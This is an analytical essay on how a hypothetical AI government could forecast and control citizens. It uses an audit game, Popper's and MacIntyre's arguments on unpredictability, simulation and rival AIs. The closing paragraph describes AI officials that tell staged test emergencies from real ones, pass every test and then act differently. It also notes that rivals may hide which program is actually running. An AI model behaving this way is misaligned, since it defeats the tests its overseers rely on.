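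### An order that audits 1,000 firms

The inspection game from game theory shows what an AI order can and can't foresee. Suppose the order taxes 1,000 firms. A firm that pays its tax gets 0. A firm that evades gains 10 if the order doesn't audit it and loses 40 if it does. An audit costs the order 1 and prevents a loss of 5 if the firm is evading.

If the order audits a share a of firms at random, an evader's average payoff is 10(1 − a) − 40a = 10 − 50a, which is zero when a is 20 percent. If a share e of firms evade, an audit saves the order 5e on average, which equals the cost of the audit when e is 20 percent. In equilibrium, the order audits 20 percent of firms and each firm evades with a 20 percent probability.

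About 200 firms then evade. If they decide independently, the number typically varies by about 13, the square root of 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8, so the order can forecast the total quite accurately. But if each firm decides by rolling dice in private, the order can't predict which ones will evade, however much computing power it has. Its best forecast for any single firm is a 20 percent chance of evasion.

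Publishing the audit list ruins it as a forecast and as a policy, because the 200 firms on the list pay their taxes and the other 800 evade them.

The order does much better if it commits to a rule, such as auditing 21 percent of firms, chosen by lottery after they file their tax returns. An evader then loses 0.5 on average, so every firm pays.

| What the order does | Audits | Firms that evade | Cost to the order |
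|---|---|---|---|
| Audits nobody | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Publishes a list of 200 firms | 200 | 800 | 4,200 |
| Audits every firm | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Keeps the list secret, without committing to a rate | About 200 | About 200 | About 1,000 |
| Commits to a lottery for 210 audits | 210 | 0 | 210 |

Under the lottery, the order can announce that no firm will evade, and the forecast comes true. The order gives up knowing beforehand which firms it will audit, but it can then predict what all of them will do.

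The accuracy of the forecast depends heavily on firms deciding independently. Suppose every firm follows the same AI adviser, which makes one random draw for all its clients. Each firm still has a 20 percent chance of evading, and the average number of evaders is still 200. But in four years out of five no firm evades, and in the fifth all 1,000 do. The standard deviation rises from 13 firms to 400, and a forecast of 200 always misses by at least 200. Even a correlation of 0.01 between any two firms' decisions raises the standard deviation to about 42.

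An order that audits firms one at a time could exploit a shared draw. If the first audit found evasion, the order would know that everyone had evaded, and it could audit the rest. An adviser that foresaw this would draw separately for each client. So the danger to the order comes mainly from links that the firms don't know about, such as a flaw that all copies of their adviser share.

### What each remedy costs

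The lottery looks almost free in the table, but only if the order can commit to the audits. When every firm pays, audits find nothing, and the order could save 210 by skipping them. Firms that suspected this would start evading again, just as people build on a flood plain when they expect levees. An AI order might solve this problem better than a human government by letting firms inspect the lottery program and count the audits afterwards. But it would lose the discretion to pardon a firm that deserved mercy, or to call off the audits in a year when the inspectors had more urgent work. And if one audit in 100 wrongly convicts an honest firm, the order would punish about two firms a year, all of them innocent because no firm is evading.

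The order must also know roughly how much firms gain from evasion, though an upper limit is enough. Suppose the gain is spread evenly across firms from 5 to 15. A 21 percent audit rate then leaves about 440 firms evading. The order doesn't have to find out which firms those are, because a 28 percent rate makes evasion unprofitable even for the firm that gains most, and the extra audits cost only 70.

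Secrecy is less reliable, because acting on a forecast can reveal it. In Scriven's example, the insurance agent who turned down a bad driver in effect announced his forecast. Auditors do the same when they book a visit or ask for records. Suppose half of the firms on the secret list find out in time to correct their returns. A firm that evades unless it gets a warning now averages 10 − 30a, so the order must audit a third of all firms, up from a fifth, to make evasion unprofitable. Over a long period, the pattern of audits would reveal any fixed rule behind them. A secret forecast also can't help the people it is about, such as drivers who want to know which road will be quicker.

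Without a commitment, the only forecast the order could announce that would come true is 200 evaders. If it announced fewer, firms would expect no audits, because audits wouldn't be worth their cost, and all of them would evade. If it announced more, they would expect it to audit everyone, and none would evade. At exactly 200, firms do equally well either way, so they have no incentive to keep the number there. The forecast of zero evaders under the lottery is much more stable, because any firm that evaded would be worse off. Where several forecasts would come true, as with the bank that could have 20 withdrawals or 1,000, choosing which to publish is a policy decision that the order could abuse.

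Conditional forecasts would let the order compare policies before choosing one. Here it would forecast 1,000 evaders for audit rates below 20 percent and none for rates above. But it can learn such numbers only by trying different rates, for example 10 percent in one province and 30 percent in another, which leaves some provinces with the worse policy during the experiment. The Lucas critique also applies, because firms that know the rate is experimental may behave differently than if they thought it was permanent.

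A government can forecast totals without restricting anyone's freedom, and totals are enough for most of what it does. If one citizen in 1,000 plots against the order each year, a country of ten million has about 10,000 plotters, give or take 100, and the order can hire the right number of guards. But the plot that succeeds may involve twelve people, and the order can't identify them from the total.

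The remaining remedy is to take away people's means of reacting. An order that ran every bank account could deduct the tax itself, and its forecast of zero evasion would be correct because firms had no choice. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told Harford that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is "to make them be there". In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), she calls surveillance and prediction the two most effective methods of social control, and argues that many predictions are disguised bids for power.

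Her claim that predictions fulfil themselves only if people believe them and act accordingly is too reassuring in a case like this one. A bank's default forecast can help bring about a default even if the applicant never hears of it. A government with full control over people's money or movements could fulfil many of its forecasts in the same way.

Besides being unjust, this control has practical drawbacks. When a firm evades a tax, that can be evidence that the tax is too heavy for it. If no firm can evade, the order loses this evidence and others like it, which it needs to find its mistakes. The hospital that withdrew treatment from every patient its model expected to die had the same problem, because it couldn't learn whether any of them would have survived with treatment. Control is also rarely complete. Some prisoners escape, for example, even though a prison governor can say where nearly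 every prisoner will be on a given night.

### Reactions that nobody could foresee

All these remedies assume that the order knows what people might do, even if it doesn't know which of those things they will do. Several philosophers have argued that no one can know this. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper gave a short argument:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
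2. No one can predict scientifically what will become known only later, because predicting a discovery in full means already having made it.
3. So no one can predict the future course of history.

He applied the second step to calculating machines as well as people, and to whole societies of predictors. He did not think the argument ruled out every social forecast. An economist can still predict what will happen under stated conditions.

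The second step is weaker against a government that knows more than its subjects. Nobody can foresee a discovery that is new to everyone, but an AI order that was better at science than its citizens could often make their discoveries first and prepare for them. It couldn't do this for its own future discoveries, or for those of an equally capable rival. It could also slow the growth of knowledge by controlling research, but it would lose the medicines and defences that research would have produced.

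Alasdair MacIntyre extended Popper's argument in *After Virtue* (1981), a book on moral philosophy that attacks the authority of managers and experts. He imagines someone in the Stone Age who predicts that another person will soon invent the wheel. When asked what a wheel is, the forecaster describes one and so invents it. *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a university teaching outline of the book, lists four sources of unpredictability: new ideas, choices people have not yet made, the game-like character of social life, and pure chance, such as the shape of Cleopatra's nose.

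The point about undecided choices is the most awkward for an AI order. MacIntyre grants that an observer might predict a person's choice before that person can. But the observer can't predict anything that depends on its own undecided choices, and the more an order controls, the more of the future depends on its decisions. It can reduce the difficulty by deciding earlier. Once it has committed to the audit lottery, for example, its own behaviour is no longer one of the unknowns.

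In the audit example, chance keeps the AI order from knowing which firms will evade, and strategic firms react to whatever it announces, but it can still stop evasion. MacIntyre himself accepted that much of life is predictable, including people's schedules, statistical regularities and the lasting effects of social conditions. Lee McIntyre goes further in *Comments on MacIntyre* (2013), arguing that explanation in the natural sciences is a good model for dealing with some of the messiness of social science.

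MacIntyre, who had human managers in mind, concluded that a successful organisation needs to be flexible, and that a manager who claims to foresee and control events is acting a part. An AI order could be flexible in this way by relying on reacting quickly.

Harel's argument about unforeseen inventions draws on the economist Bruno Frey, who attributes the difficulty to people's creativity. Harel adds that a theory may start to fail when it becomes public and credible, because more people then act on its predictions. This problem would be unusually severe for an AI order with a good record, because almost everyone would react to its forecasts. The same record would also make forecasting easier in one way, because a forecaster whom everyone believes doesn't have to guess how many people believe the forecast.

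An order can often cope with an invention it didn't foresee. Suppose the firms invent a form of evasion that no audit detects, and all 1,000 adopt it. If the order takes a year to notice and close the loophole, it loses 5,000. If it takes a month, it loses about 420, because it reacted faster, not because it predicted anything. This seems to me the strongest reply to Popper, MacIntyre and Frey, because a ruler needs control more than foresight. The reply fails for surprises that the order can't recover from, such as a new weapon that destroys it in an afternoon, and those are the ones that matter for a government meant to last a million years.

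### Simulated populations

The order might also simulate people's reactions before they happen. In *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, Lohse (2025) examines three arguments that some social events are unpredictable in principle: that societies are too opaque, that they are chaotic, and that no laws connect individuals to the whole. He finds that none holds up against what social scientists actually do. He uses "prediction" to mean a rough forecast with some probability, since nobody expects to know exactly what a group will do on a given day.

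One of Lohse's examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhoods. Two types of agent live on a grid, and each moves if more than, say, 70 percent of its neighbours are of the other type. Every agent would accept being in a minority, yet the agents end up in separate districts. No formula gives the final pattern, so the only way to find it is to run the model step by step. The philosopher Mark Bedau doubts that this counts as prediction. Lohse replies that much scientific forecasting works this way, and that a computer can finish the steps before a real neighbourhood does.

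An AI order could fill such a model with simulated citizens who read and react to its announcements, then adjust each forecast to their reactions, as DynaMIT does for traffic. If the simulated engineers were as inventive as real ones, some inventions would appear in the simulation before they appeared in the real world. That would partly answer Frey, because the order wouldn't need past data on an idea that its simulation had produced.

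Simulation has limits that more computing power would not remove. Even a perfect copy of the mixed markets that Saxena and colleagues ran would have put the chance of a bubble at only slightly more than half. Simulated people may also be too alike, as the language models studied by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues were, and an AI order that relied on them could predict a spread of 400 where the real one was 13.

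The order must also include itself in its simulation, because citizens respond to what it does. If it decides by running simulations, the simulated order must run them too, and so on without end. The order can avoid this regress by following a simple rule such as "audit 21 percent by lottery," which takes one line to simulate. Here again, it becomes more predictable to itself by giving up some freedom to respond.

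### Governing people

An AI order far more capable than its citizens could use most of these remedies. It could secretly predict anyone who reasoned less far than it did and didn't choose at random. Choosing at random would keep a person's next move unpredictable, but it wouldn't protect them from a rule like the audit lottery, which makes evasion a bad bet however they choose.

The order would therefore be poor at predicting what each citizen would do, but much better at keeping most of them from doing what it tried to prevent. Deterrence requires a penalty large enough to matter. Scriven's contrarian, who values surprising the forecaster above everything else, would evade even at a loss. If 1 percent of the firms were like this, about ten would evade every year, and the order could allow for them in its forecast, but not for a contrarian whose single act would bring it down.

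Citizens with capable AI advisers are a harder case, since an adviser may reason as far as the order does. The advisers might also find the same loophole on the same day and tell all their clients. The order could ban strong advisers or supply them itself. Supplying them would let it see what everyone was planning, and a single flaw in the advice would reach the whole population at once.

### Facing an equal

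Several remedies fail against a rival AI of equal ability. With only one rival, the order can't forecast a total across many actors. If the two have a treaty with the same payoffs as the tax example, and the order has not committed to an inspection rate, the rival cheats with a probability of 20 percent each year. The order loses some money when 200 firms in 1,000 evade, but a single rival cheating at that rate has an 89 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten years.

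Commitment still helps, but the order must be able to punish. Suppose the rival gains 10 by cheating undetected and is strong enough to limit its loss to 5 if caught. It expects to lose by cheating only if the order inspects more than two-thirds of the time. If the order can't impose any loss, it has to inspect constantly.

Foresight is also weaker against an equal. Two equals can't both work through each other's reasoning, as the proofs about mutual prediction showed. Popper's argument applies fully, because an equal may discover a weapon that the order hasn't thought of. Reacting quickly also helps less against an opponent who is just as quick.

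Equals can let each other read their programs and make their cooperation depend on what they read, an option that a government and its citizens usually lack. This works only if each can check that the program it reads is the one running, and rivals have reasons to hide that. Where the check is possible, the most predictable arrangement may be for the rivals to build one joint institution with published rules. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume something like this when they suppose that most of the world's powers agree to set up the order. Their argument therefore covers an order that no longer has an equal outside it.

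An AI order might still have equals inside it, because its officials would be AI systems about as capable as the system supervising them. Unlike a human ruler, the order could copy an official and watch how the copy behaved in a staged emergency. But an official that could tell staged emergencies from real ones could pass every test and then act differently in a real one. If the officials were all copies of one model, they would share its flaws, and a trick that fooled one inspector would fool them all. Using several different models would make this less likely, but the order would then have to learn to predict each one separately.
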